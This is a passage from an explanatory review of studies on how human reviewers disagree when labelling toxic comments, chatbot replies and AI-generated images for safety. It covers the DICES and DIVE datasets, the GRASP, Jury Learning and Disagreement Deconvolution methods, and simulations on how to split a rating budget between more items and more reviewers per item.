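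The reviewers also answered questions about seven attitudes. One was racist belief, which Sap and colleagues measured with an established questionnaire on resentment towards minorities and denial of racial inequality. Linguistic purism is the view that there is one correct way to use English. The table gives the correlations from the first study between each attitude, or conservative politics, and how racist the reviewer found the posts:

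| Reviewer's attitude | Anti-Black posts | African American English posts |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | no significant link |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 | no significant link |
| Altruism | 0.44 | no significant link |
| Empathy | 0.29 | no significant link |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | no significant link |
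| Linguistic purism | −0.17 | no significant link |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) |

Squaring the correlation shows that racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, which is a lot for a single attitude. Some of this overlap is almost inevitable. One of the posts asks why there is no white history month, and a reviewer who expresses that kind of resentment in a questionnaire is unlikely to call the post racist. Still, a developer who happened to recruit many such reviewers would get quite different labels.

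The reviewers' race mattered much less. Black reviewers rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white reviewers rated them 3.59, a difference equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.1. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found those posts, or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. A racially mixed panel would therefore not necessarily have a mix of the attitudes that shape the ratings.

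Sap and colleagues conclude that conservative reviewers and those with racist beliefs were more likely to see posts in African American English as toxic. The evidence about racist beliefs is weak. In the first study, they account for less than 1% of the variation. In the second, their link with ratings of offensiveness narrowly missed significance, and they had no significant link with ratings of racism. Conservatives in the second study did rate the posts as more offensive and more racist, but those posts could also contain swearing, and in the first study conservatives and traditionalists had objected more to swearing of any kind. They may have been reacting partly to the swearing rather than the dialect.

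Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that news sites use to moderate comments. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of reviewers who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of reviewers who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Sap and colleagues call this analysis a pilot. The result suggests but doesn't establish that a classifier can reflect one group's view of what counts as an insult.

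### Disagreement over 107,620 comments

The largest of these studies is *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021). The researchers paid 17,280 Americans to judge 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. At least one reviewer saw some toxicity in 72% of the comments whose middle rating was "not at all toxic".

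These figures exaggerate how much people disagree about an ordinary comment, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately included more of the kinds of comments that had divided reviewers most in a pilot. Even so, reviewers who agreed that a comment was toxic rarely agreed on why. When all five reviewers considered a comment toxic, they chose the same set of reasons (insult, threat, profanity and so on) only 0.4% of the time.

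Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic of a reviewer changed the odds of calling a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other characteristics constant. For LGBTQ+ reviewers, the odds were 1.64 times those of other reviewers. If someone else would call 20% of the comments toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ reviewer would call about 29% toxic. Having been a target of online abuse multiplied the odds by 1.48, while having witnessed abuse of other people multiplied them by 0.78, perhaps because witnesses get used to it. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority multiplied the odds by only 1.13, and men and women did not differ significantly. Religion had the largest effect, with reviewers who called it very important having 1.84 times the odds of those who called it unimportant.

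Existing classifiers suited few of these people well. Of the comments that Perspective rated 90% likely to be toxic, the reviewers agreed about only half. Kumar and colleagues kept Perspective's scores but changed the score at which it flags a comment. Choosing a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and choosing one for each person improved it by 86%. Much of the disagreement was evidently between individuals within the same demographic group.

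### Separating stable opinions from slips

A reviewer who calls a comment toxic may hold that opinion firmly, or may have misread the comment or clicked the wrong button. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much disagreement remains after such mistakes are removed. It defines a reviewer's "primary label" as the one the reviewer would give most often if asked about the same comment repeatedly, with no memory of earlier answers.

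Their main example is a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, most of which had four to ten reviewers. It contains about 100,000 labels from people who judged the same comment more than once.

1. Group the comments by how divided the reviewers were, and count how often people contradicted themselves. Where 55% to 60% of the labels were "toxic", repeated labels differed 29.1% of the time.
2. Work out how often a single label is a slip. If each label has a chance p of departing from the reviewer's primary label, two labels differ when exactly one of them departs, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to 0.291 gives p ≈ 0.177.
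3. Correct the split. Suppose six of ten reviewers called a comment toxic. Some of the six slipped, and so did some of the four. The estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is (0.6 − 0.177) / (1 − 2 × 0.177), or about 65%.
4. Compare the classifier's verdict with the estimated primary label of each reviewer, instead of with one majority label. If it calls this comment toxic, it is right for 65% of reviewers and wrong for 35%.

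Gordon and colleagues report the result as ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A real classifier scored 0.973 against the majority labels and 0.726 against the primary labels. Better engineering could hardly have raised the second score, because an imaginary classifier that always predicted the majority correctly would have scored only 0.734. The same imaginary classifier did well on tasks with less room for opinion, matching 99.7% of primary labels about which meaning of a word a sentence used and 91.1% of those about what an image showed. It matched 62.6% of those on the credibility of climate news articles.

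Recall, the share of "toxic" labels that the classifier catches, shows most clearly what a majority vote discards. The imaginary classifier's recall was 49.4%, which means that about half of all the stable judgements that a comment was toxic came from reviewers whom the others outvoted.

The correction for slips is only approximate. Gordon and colleagues checked it on cases where one person had judged the same comment at least three times, which made the primary label fairly clear. The correction closed about a third of the gap between the uncorrected ROC AUC and the ROC AUC based on those clearer labels.

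### Choosing the jury

If reviewers hold stable and conflicting opinions, a developer can decide openly whose opinions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for doing this in *Jury Learning*. They used the ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues to train a model that predicts how each reviewer would rate a new comment, somewhat as a film recommendation service predicts what a viewer will like. The model combines the text of the comment with information about the reviewer and the reviewer's groups.

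The user then fills twelve jury seats, for example with six women and six men, or with more Black jurors for comments about race. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages. The system also reports how many juries would have reached a different verdict, and the smallest change in membership that would reverse it.

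On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual reviewers were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black reviewers, with an error of 1.12; the model reduced this to 0.65. A version given the reviewers' groups but not their individual identities had an overall error of 0.81. This fits Kumar and colleagues' results with thresholds, where information about the individual also helped much more than information about the group.

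To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities and analysed the choices of 16. The reviewers who labelled the training data were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members, and most of the moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation. On average, 13.6% of the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. The changed verdicts were mostly on contested comments. Two reviewers picked at random disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

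That 13.6% probably overstates the effect of choosing the jury, because the verdicts came from a new and better model as well as a different jury. Even when the jury was the ten people who had rated a comment, the new model predicted their average with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some verdicts would therefore have changed whichever jury the moderators had picked. A cleaner test would have run the new model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that matched the original reviewers.

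### One label or many

Researchers disagree about how developers should handle differences between reviewers' labels. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of labelling. "Descriptive" labelling records reviewers' own opinions and preserves the differences between them. "Prescriptive" labelling asks reviewers to apply one written standard, whatever they think. A researcher studying beliefs about hate speech needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a platform's content policy may need prescriptive ones.

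The case for a single label starts from that engineer's problem. The platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect it to treat similar comments alike. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most existing datasets should ideally be prescriptive, since they are meant to train classifiers, which requires consistent labels. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes how a platform might write the instructions, drawing on the region's hate speech laws and current political climate. On this view, vague instructions cause much of the disagreement, and better ones would remove it.

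The opposing view is that a single label conceals real differences of opinion, often to the disadvantage of the people the comments target. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) calls the attempt to minimise disagreement a "gross oversimplification", because disagreement can come from the reviewer, the text or the context. Gordon and colleagues take this view in both of their papers, at least for questions such as what counts as harassment.

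Repeated labels allow a partial test of how much disagreement is noise. Against the raw labels in the Jigsaw data, the imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority scored 0.697, or 0.303 short of perfect. Removing slips with the method described above raised the score to 0.734, closing about 12% of that gap. A second method, which infers a person's stable opinion from the ratings of similar people, raised it to 0.806, closing about 36%. Most of the disagreement was therefore stable, though the estimated share of noise depends heavily on the method.

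However, reviewers who consistently disagree may share the same values but understand the question differently. If one thinks "toxic" covers any swearing and another doesn't, each will give the same answer when asked again. Repeating the question therefore can't reveal the difference in interpretation, but a clearer instruction might lead them to agree. Sap, Kumar and their colleagues asked people for their own perceptions and gave them no policy to follow, so their studies can't settle whether the disagreements came from values or interpretation.

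The limited evidence about instructions is mixed. ElSherief and colleagues needed seven rounds of practice to reach moderate agreement, which suggests that training helps but that a definition alone is not enough. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* cites one study in which giving reviewers a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement, and another in which expert moderators on a popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of the removed posts. Consistent labels can also be unfair. Sap and colleagues point out that some datasets with detailed definitions are still biased against African American English.

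A majority label can hide the judgement of the people a comment targets. About 16% of Kumar and colleagues' reviewers were LGBTQ+. If five reviewers were drawn at random from this pool for each comment, about 42% of comments would have no LGBTQ+ reviewer, and only about 3% would have an LGBTQ+ majority. If only LGBTQ+ reviewers recognised a coded insult, the majority vote would almost always record it as harmless.

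But the outvoted reviewers aren't mainly the targets of abuse. The most religious reviewers were the most likely to call comments toxic, and they were especially likely to label toxic comments as profane. Removing every comment that a minority of reviewers objects to would satisfy them as well as LGBTQ+ users, but it would also remove a lot of harmless swearing. To tell these objections apart, a developer has to keep each reviewer's labels and reasons, along with some information about who they are. This puts reviewers' privacy at risk, since details such as sexual orientation could leak.

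More recently, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, tried to explain when each approach applies by placing labelling tasks on a scale. At one end are observable facts, such as how often a name appears in a document, where any disagreement is an error. In the middle are patterns that instructions can define well, though some cases remain ambiguous. At the other end are judgements that draw on a person's own experience and beliefs, such as whether language is sexist, where disagreement is information worth keeping.

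Even for highly subjective judgements, Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions, practice rounds and a small pilot, after which someone reads the disagreements and fixes those caused by the task. They warn against pushing much further for agreement. They cite a study of television violence whose researchers pursued agreement so single-mindedly that their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime drama full of fighting. The reviewers applied the rules consistently, but few viewers would have accepted the result. This anecdote doesn't show how often strict rules go wrong, but a hate speech policy could fail in the same way if it listed every forbidden phrase and didn't account for irony.

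The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A platform needs one decision for each comment, but asking five strangers for their opinions and counting the votes applies no written policy and discards the minority's view. The platform could instead study how different groups read the same comments, write a policy, train reviewers to apply it, and check the results against the opinions of the people the comments target. Or it could choose a jury and publish its composition, as *Jury Learning* recommends. In both cases someone has to decide whose judgement counts, and Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms may use a jury to avoid taking a position and to escape blame for the outcome.

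## The DICES dataset: chatbot safety rated by large, mixed panels

Kumar and colleagues had five reviewers per comment, which was enough to show that groups differ on average but too few to show how any one group judged a particular comment. Google's DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) has roughly 70 to 120 reviewers per item, deliberately drawn from a mix of groups, so a developer can see how many reviewers in each group called a chatbot's reply unsafe.

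### How Google built the dataset

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws two sets of conversations from about 8,000 produced during Google's work on LaMDA, an early chatbot model. In exchanges of at most five turns, people tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. DICES-990 has 990 conversations and compares reviewers in the United States and India, while DICES-350 has 350 and compares groups within the United States. About 22% of the conversations concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender.

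For DICES-350, the researchers wanted 120 reviewers, with equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latino and white). They recruited 123, some of them multiracial, and each judged all 350 conversations. For each conversation, reviewers answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy such as endorsing a brand. A single "yes" made that reviewer's overall rating "unsafe".

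This rule is sensitive to mistakes. A reviewer who mistakenly answered "yes" to a random 2% of the questions would rate about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe, because each conversation has 16 questions. In DICES-350, 33% of the overall ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe". Some of the "unsafe" ratings are probably mistakes, but Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate mistakes from sincere differences of opinion.

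The large, varied panel didn't reproduce the judgement of Google's safety experts, who also labelled the 350 conversations. The experts' labels differed from the panel's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. On 30%, the experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while on only 4% the experts chose safe and the majority chose unsafe. The experts write the company's safety guidelines, so they may have noticed dangers that the panel missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard.

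After the reviewing, the researchers removed 19 of the 123 reviewers for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, add that the team also looked for people who disagreed with the others unusually often, and read their answers before excluding anyone. This criterion is risky in a study of disagreement, because a sincere reviewer with a rare opinion can look careless. The published breakdowns are fairly reassuring. The team removed similar proportions of Black (6 of 29), white (5 of 30), Asian (5 of 26) and multiracial (3 of 16) reviewers, though it removed none of the 22 Latino reviewers.

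Sources give different numbers of reviewers, mostly because some count people before these exclusions and others after them. DICES-350 started with 123 reviewers and kept 104, while DICES-990 started with 173 and kept 160. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well AI models simulate human answers, uses 173. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, count only 119, probably because they needed personal details that some reviewers hadn't given. (The original paper lists an age group for only 117 of the 173.) Homan and colleagues combine the two sets and report 252 reviewers after exclusions, 12 fewer than the sum of 104 and 160. Some people took part in more than one round of reviewing, which may explain the gap, but the published figures don't fully agree.

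### Which groups differed

In one of the conversations, a person suggests looking for the "lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the person returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 reviewers called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black reviewers, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of white reviewers. An all-white panel that answered as these white reviewers did would not have had a majority for "unsafe".

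Homan and colleagues chose that conversation as an illustration. To look for patterns across all 1,340 conversations, they used multilevel models, which treat each rating as a sum of several parts:

rating = baseline + reviewer's general severity + conversation's general riskiness + effects of race, gender, age and education + error

Estimating the parts together makes it less likely that a few severe reviewers, or a batch of especially nasty conversations, will look like a difference between groups. It also helps to separate traits that overlap. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in DICES-350, 18 of the 25 white reviewers were Generation X or older, while 13 of the 23 Black reviewers were Generation Z, so a raw comparison of the two races is partly a comparison of ages.

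Homan and colleagues found no clear difference between the main racial groups when other traits were held constant, and only an uncertain one between men and women. They found more differences between groups defined by both race and gender. South Asian women were substantially more likely than white reviewers to call a conversation unsafe. East Asian women's odds of doing so were 53.5% lower than white men's.

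Analysing one trait at a time can hide such differences because opposite effects cancel. For example, East Asian men and white women might call 40% of conversations unsafe, while East Asian women and white men call 20% unsafe. If the four groups are equally large, each race averages 30%, and so does each gender. A developer who looked at race and gender separately would conclude that neither mattered.

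Combining traits describes the groups better but hardly improves the prediction of individual ratings. The models with combined and separate traits both explained about 60% of the variation in ratings, and most of that came from differences between individual reviewers and between conversations. Age had a strong effect in both models, but the paper contradicts itself about the direction. One passage says older reviewers chose "safe" less often, while the discussion says younger reviewers were more likely to choose "unsafe".

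The analyses of DICES by Aroyo, Homan, Prabhakaran and their colleagues all use the overall rating, so they can't show whether groups differed about a particular kind of harm, such as misinformation or bias. Homan and colleagues also examined severity, using experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. Between the most benign and the most extreme conversations, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% to 53% for Indigenous reviewers and by only 11 percentage points for white reviewers. But the dataset has only ten Indigenous reviewers.

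### GRASP: agreement within and across groups

Suppose that 20 people judge one chatbot reply, and five of them belong to group A:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Share calling it unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 3 | 12 | 20% |
| Whole panel | 7 | 13 | 35% |

A majority vote records the reply as safe, although four of the five people in group A think it unsafe. If the developer gave the two groups equal weight, the vote would be tied. If the developer had hired only five of the 20 people, chosen at random, a majority of them would have said "unsafe" 21% of the time.

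GRASP (Group Associations in Perspectives) is a method for finding out whether such a split is systematic. It works as follows.

1. Measure agreement within the group. Group A has 10 possible pairs of reviewers, and 6 of those pairs agree, which is 60%.
2. Measure agreement across groups. There are 75 ways to pair a member of group A with someone else, and 24 of those pairs agree, which is 32%.
3. Divide the first figure by the second: 0.60 / 0.32 ≈ 1.9. A ratio of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference to agreement. Below 1, members agree more with outsiders than with each other.
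4. Run a permutation test. Shuffle the group labels among the 20 people, leave their votes alone and calculate the ratio again. After many shuffles, count how often a random "group A" gives a ratio at least as high as the real one.

In this example, about 11% of shuffles do, so a single conversation is weak evidence that group A is different. The real analysis uses all 350 conversations and replaces the percentages with Krippendorff's alpha and a similar chance-corrected measure for pairs from different groups. Each shuffle keeps a reviewer's 350 judgements together because one person's judgements aren't independent of each other, although many standard tests assume they are.

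These are some of the results that Prabhakaran and colleagues obtained for DICES-350:

| Group | Reviewers | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
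| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The ratios for all men and all women did not differ significantly from chance, while those for the five combined groups did. After the researchers corrected for testing many groups, only the white men's ratio remained significant, and it is based on nine people. Agreement was low in every group. The highest alpha was 0.238, among the Latina women.

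A group can have a high ratio without noticing dangers that other people miss. The white men agreed with each other largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole panel. A low ratio may mean that the category is too broad. "Asian women" could include both South Asian and East Asian women, and Homan and colleagues found that these two groups' ratings differed from white reviewers' in opposite directions.

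Using GRASP, Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant effect of age in DICES-350, although Homan and colleagues found a strong one. The two methods measure different things, and Homan and colleagues also used the larger set. A group can be stricter than average without its members agreeing especially well about which conversations are unsafe. When Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GRASP to a second dataset, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries judged offensive social media posts, both age and region were significant. A developer recruiting reviewers therefore can't assume that the traits that mattered for one kind of item will matter for another.

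### DIVE: the same approach with images

DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation) fills some of the gaps in DICES. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited equal-sized groups for each of the 30 combinations of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. After attention checks, 637 reviewers remained. They judged 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Of these, 450 raised questions of bias, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent. Each reviewer saw about 50 images and rated, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

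The images came from a public competition to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Rastogi and colleagues preferred images that an earlier group trained in safety policy had disagreed about. Alpha for the whole panel was only 0.24, which reflects this choice as well as the difficulty of the task.

The probability that a randomly chosen Black reviewer gave a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen white reviewer was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. For women compared with men, it was 0.55. For Generation Z compared with Generation X, it was 0.503, which is statistically significant in a dataset this large but too small to matter. In the GRASP analysis of DIVE, the most cohesive groups were Black reviewers of Generation Z and Black millennials, with ratios of about 1.4 and 1.3. The DICES-350 result for white men did not recur in DIVE, where their ratio was only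 1.02.

DIVE also shows where the groups differ. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings of an image from one group and five from everybody else, and looked for images that the group, on average, rated unsafe and the others rated safe. The South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 of the 450 bias images this way, about 6%. South Asian reviewers also flagged several violent and explicit images that others passed, and Black reviewers flagged several violent ones. Women flagged 9 to 14 images of each type that men passed.

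The researchers drew the ratings 100 times, but this gives less assurance than it seems to, because the five ratings in each draw came from nearly the same people. Each image had about 32 ratings, with only about six from any one ethnic group. Some of the 24 to 28 images may simply have had a few unusually strict reviewers.

In DIVE, the policy-trained panel missed many bias images that the mixed panel found harmful. The researchers had no demographic information about the policy-trained reviewers, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explained what those reviewers missed. In DICES, the experts were stricter than the mixed panel, so mixed panels aren't always more cautious than specialists.

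### What reviewers wrote in their own words

The DIVE reviewers could add a comment to any rating, and they wrote 5,372 comments. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) looked through these comments for reasons that the fixed labels (bias, explicit, violent) did not cover.

One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man, and the image looked like a man covered in blood. Twenty-eight reviewers marked it as violent. One noted that "without the explanations people will think its blood stains". The label "violent" doesn't show whether a reviewer objected to the prompt, to the image, or to how the image would look to someone who hadn't seen the prompt. Other reviewers made the distinction in writing, saying that a prompt was racist but the image harmless, or the reverse.

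Poor image quality affected the ratings too. Some reviewers found distorted faces disturbing, and one took the distortion as a sign that the person was in pain, whereas developers usually treat it as a technical fault. Fear was the most common emotion in the comments, with 233 mentions, and appeared even in comments on images the reviewers had marked harmless. Reviewers also seemed to rank harms. Nudity is easy to recognise, and it sometimes drew attention away from a stereotype in the same image. Wang and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for a primary and a secondary reason, so that the more obvious harm doesn't hide the other.

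The groups differed more when reviewers rated harm to themselves than when they rated harm to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black reviewers averaged 1.09 for harm to themselves and white reviewers 0.70, a gap of 0.39. For harm to others, the averages were 1.23 and 1.04, a gap of 0.19. The gap between women and men also shrank, from 0.21 to 0.08. A developer who asked only how other people would feel would therefore see much less disagreement between the groups. Wang and colleagues suspected that women's scores reflected the many sexual images of women, but the pattern barely changed when they left out the 350 sexual and gender-related images.

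A small share of the reviewers wrote a disproportionate number of the comments. A third wrote none, while 14% wrote more than 20 each. The comments help identify reasons missing from a rubric, but they are a poor guide to how common those reasons are.

### Groups, opinions and the choice of a rule

The assumption behind recruiting by demographic group, that different groups bring different opinions, is only weakly true. Saakyan and colleagues fitted multilevel models to eight safety datasets, including DICES-990 and DIVE, and found that most of the variation was between people of the same background. Accounting for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the variance between reviewers by about 5% on average. Accounting for cultural zone, meaning a set of countries with similar values and history, gave a similar reduction. For DICES-990, the reductions were 7.4% and 7.6% respectively.

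These percentages measure only how severe a reviewer is in general, so they would miss a group that was stricter than others about references to lynching but more relaxed about swearing. Still, Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that a person's moral values or past ratings predict new ratings better than demographics do, and Sap and colleagues' measurements of racial attitudes also suggest that information about individuals is more useful. Saakyan and colleagues support demographic recruitment for a practical reason, which is that values are expensive to collect. On that argument, a mixed panel is more likely to include somebody who recognises a given insult, but one Black reviewer's rating doesn't represent the views of Black people in general.

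To estimate what a narrow panel would miss, Saakyan and colleagues divided reviewers' countries into four cultural groups based on the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. They then counted the items that exactly one group would probably call unsafe. DICES-990, where only two of the four groups had enough reviewers, had 130 such items, or 13%. The share was around 10% in most of the other datasets.

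That estimate depends heavily on the cut-off. Saakyan and colleagues counted an item when the probability that one group would object and the others wouldn't was above 50%. Under their method, if all five of a group's ratings are "unsafe", there is a 98% chance that most of the group would agree. If two of three are, the chance is 69%, so two people's votes could be enough for an item to count. With a cut-off of 70%, the overall share fell to about 3%.

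Small groups make estimates uncertain throughout this research. Homan and colleagues estimated that Indigenous reviewers without a college education had 3.12 times the odds of calling content unsafe, but the plausible range ran from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, meaning no difference. DIVE has 30 equal groups of about 21 people, but only about one person from each group saw any given image. Saakyan and colleagues recommend multilevel models because they use everyone's ratings at once and don't require a large separate sample for each combination of traits. These models make better use of a small group's ratings, but ratings from ten people are still weak evidence about Indigenous Americans.

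Small groups also affect the choice of a decision rule. A developer who wants to protect minorities might treat a reply as unsafe whenever the majority of any group objects. Suppose there are five groups of five reviewers, and every reviewer has a 30% chance of calling a certain reply unsafe. At least one group's majority will then object 59% of the time, even though the groups don't differ. With 25 reviewers in each group, the figure drops to about 8%. The rule therefore works only with large groups, or as a signal to ask more people from the group that objected.

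Adding reviewers does not settle whether such an objection should decide the matter. The developer still has to choose whether to count everyone equally, give each group equal weight, or let the people a remark targets decide. The developer also has to choose which groups to consider. The DICES-350 raters were recruited by age and ethnicity but not by religion, which had the largest effect in Kumar and colleagues' study of toxic comments.

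## Google's rater simulations: many outputs or many reviewers

More than 100 people judged every conversation in DICES-350, which is far more than most developers can pay for. A developer with money for 1,000 judgements could have three reviewers judge each of 333 chatbot replies, or twenty reviewers judge each of 50. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to judging a restaurant, where a thousand people could each try one meal or twenty people could all try the same 50. They call the broad approach the "forest" and the deep one the "tree".

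If the developer only wants an average, simple arithmetic favours the forest. Suppose that reviewers score two models' replies to the same questions, and the developer wants to know how much better one model is on average. With N questions and K reviewers per question:

variance of the estimated difference = V_items / N + V_reviewers / (N × K)

V_items measures how much the gap between the models varies from question to question, and V_reviewers measures how much reviewers disagree about the gap on a single question. The budget fixes N × K, so the second term is the same however the developer divides the judgements, but the first term shrinks as N grows. If V_items is 0.5 and V_reviewers is 1.0, the standard error is 0.10 points with 50 questions and twenty reviewers each, 0.05 with 333 questions and three reviewers each, and 0.04 with 1,000 questions and one reviewer each.

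More reviewers per item can be worthwhile when the developer wants to know how opinion divides on each item.

### How the simulator works

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, looked for the best way to split a fixed budget between reviewing more outputs and using more reviewers per output. They couldn't afford to collect enough real judgements to try every combination, so they simulated the reviewers.

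1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, so that simulated reviewers agree on some items and split on others about as often as real ones do.
2. Generate N items with K human responses each. These serve as the reference.
3. Generate responses for two AI models. Model A answers with the same probabilities as the humans, so it is ideal by construction. Model B is the same except for some added noise.
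4. Score both models against the reference and record the difference.
5. Repeat this many times, then do it again with A's and B's responses mixed together at random, which removes any real difference between them. The p-value is the share of differences in the mixed runs that exceed those in the real ones. A value below 0.05 counts as reliably telling the models apart.

The simulations used from 100 to 50,000 judgements in total and from 1 to 500 reviewers per item. The data came from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, DICES-350, D3code (the 4,554 offensive-speech items that Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed with GRASP) and Jobs, a set of 2,000 tweets about work. Five people had answered three questions about each tweet in Jobs.

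### Majority labels and the spread of opinion

Suppose six of ten reviewers call one comment toxic, and all ten call another toxic. The majority label is "toxic" for both. A model that always answers "toxic" to both comments is 100% accurate against these labels. So is a model that answers "toxic" 60% of the time to the first comment and every time to the second, if the developer takes its most common answer.

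The total variation metric distinguishes these two models. For a yes-or-no label, it is the gap between the share of humans who answer "toxic" and the share of the model's answers that are "toxic". The model that always answers "toxic" scores 0.4 on the first comment and 0 on the second, an average of 0.2. The other model scores a perfect 0.

Measuring total variation requires a good estimate of how people split on each item, and three reviewers are too few to provide one. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, three randomly chosen reviewers will all agree 28% of the time, which makes a divisive comment look clear-cut. The standard error of the estimated share who would call it toxic is 28 percentage points with three reviewers and 11 with twenty.

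The simulations show how much the choice of metric matters. The table gives the smallest budget that reliably separated the models and the number of reviewers per item that worked best at that budget. The noise in model B was set to 0.3. The last column is the total-variation budget divided by the number of reviewers.

| Dataset | Accuracy: judgements | Accuracy: reviewers per item | Total variation: judgements | Total variation: reviewers per item | Items this leaves |
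|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | about 8 |
| DICES-350 | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | about 7 |
| Jobs, question 1 (5 labels) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | about 6 |
| Jobs, question 3 (12 labels) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | about 1 |

For accuracy, one or two reviewers per item were best in four of the five cases. More reviewers were better in the fifth, probably because it had twelve possible labels, so the most common answer among a few reviewers was often due to chance. In one set of toxicity simulations with 2,500 judgements, model A had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one reviewer per item, 65% with ten and 41% with a hundred. Pandita and colleagues explain that taking the most common of many responses hides model B's noise, so its accuracy catches up with A's, and that fewer items make the scores more erratic.

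Korn and Welty conclude that one to five reviewers per item are often too few, that more than ten are often needed, and that about 1,000 judgements can be enough if the developer divides them well. Their results support these conclusions much better for total variation than for accuracy. Every dataset had at least one metric that needed no more than 1,000 judgements, but accuracy needed 2,500 on two datasets. Their accuracy results therefore don't fully support their recommendation of "moving away from the forest".

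Even for total variation, the best number of reviewers per item depends on how reliability is measured. The p-values were best with 40 to 240 reviewers per item, but the confidence intervals were narrowest with one to ten. Adding reviewers without increasing the budget can also make results worse. In the toxicity simulations with 2,500 judgements in total, model A came out ahead on total variation in 86% of runs with one reviewer per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250.

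The same team had already found that numerical ratings benefit from more reviewers per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common metrics, and that collecting as many as 100 could be a better use of a fixed budget. One of the main metrics was the average distance between a model's score and the human mean on each item. With few reviewers, noise in that mean can hide a small difference between models.

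### Evidence for more items

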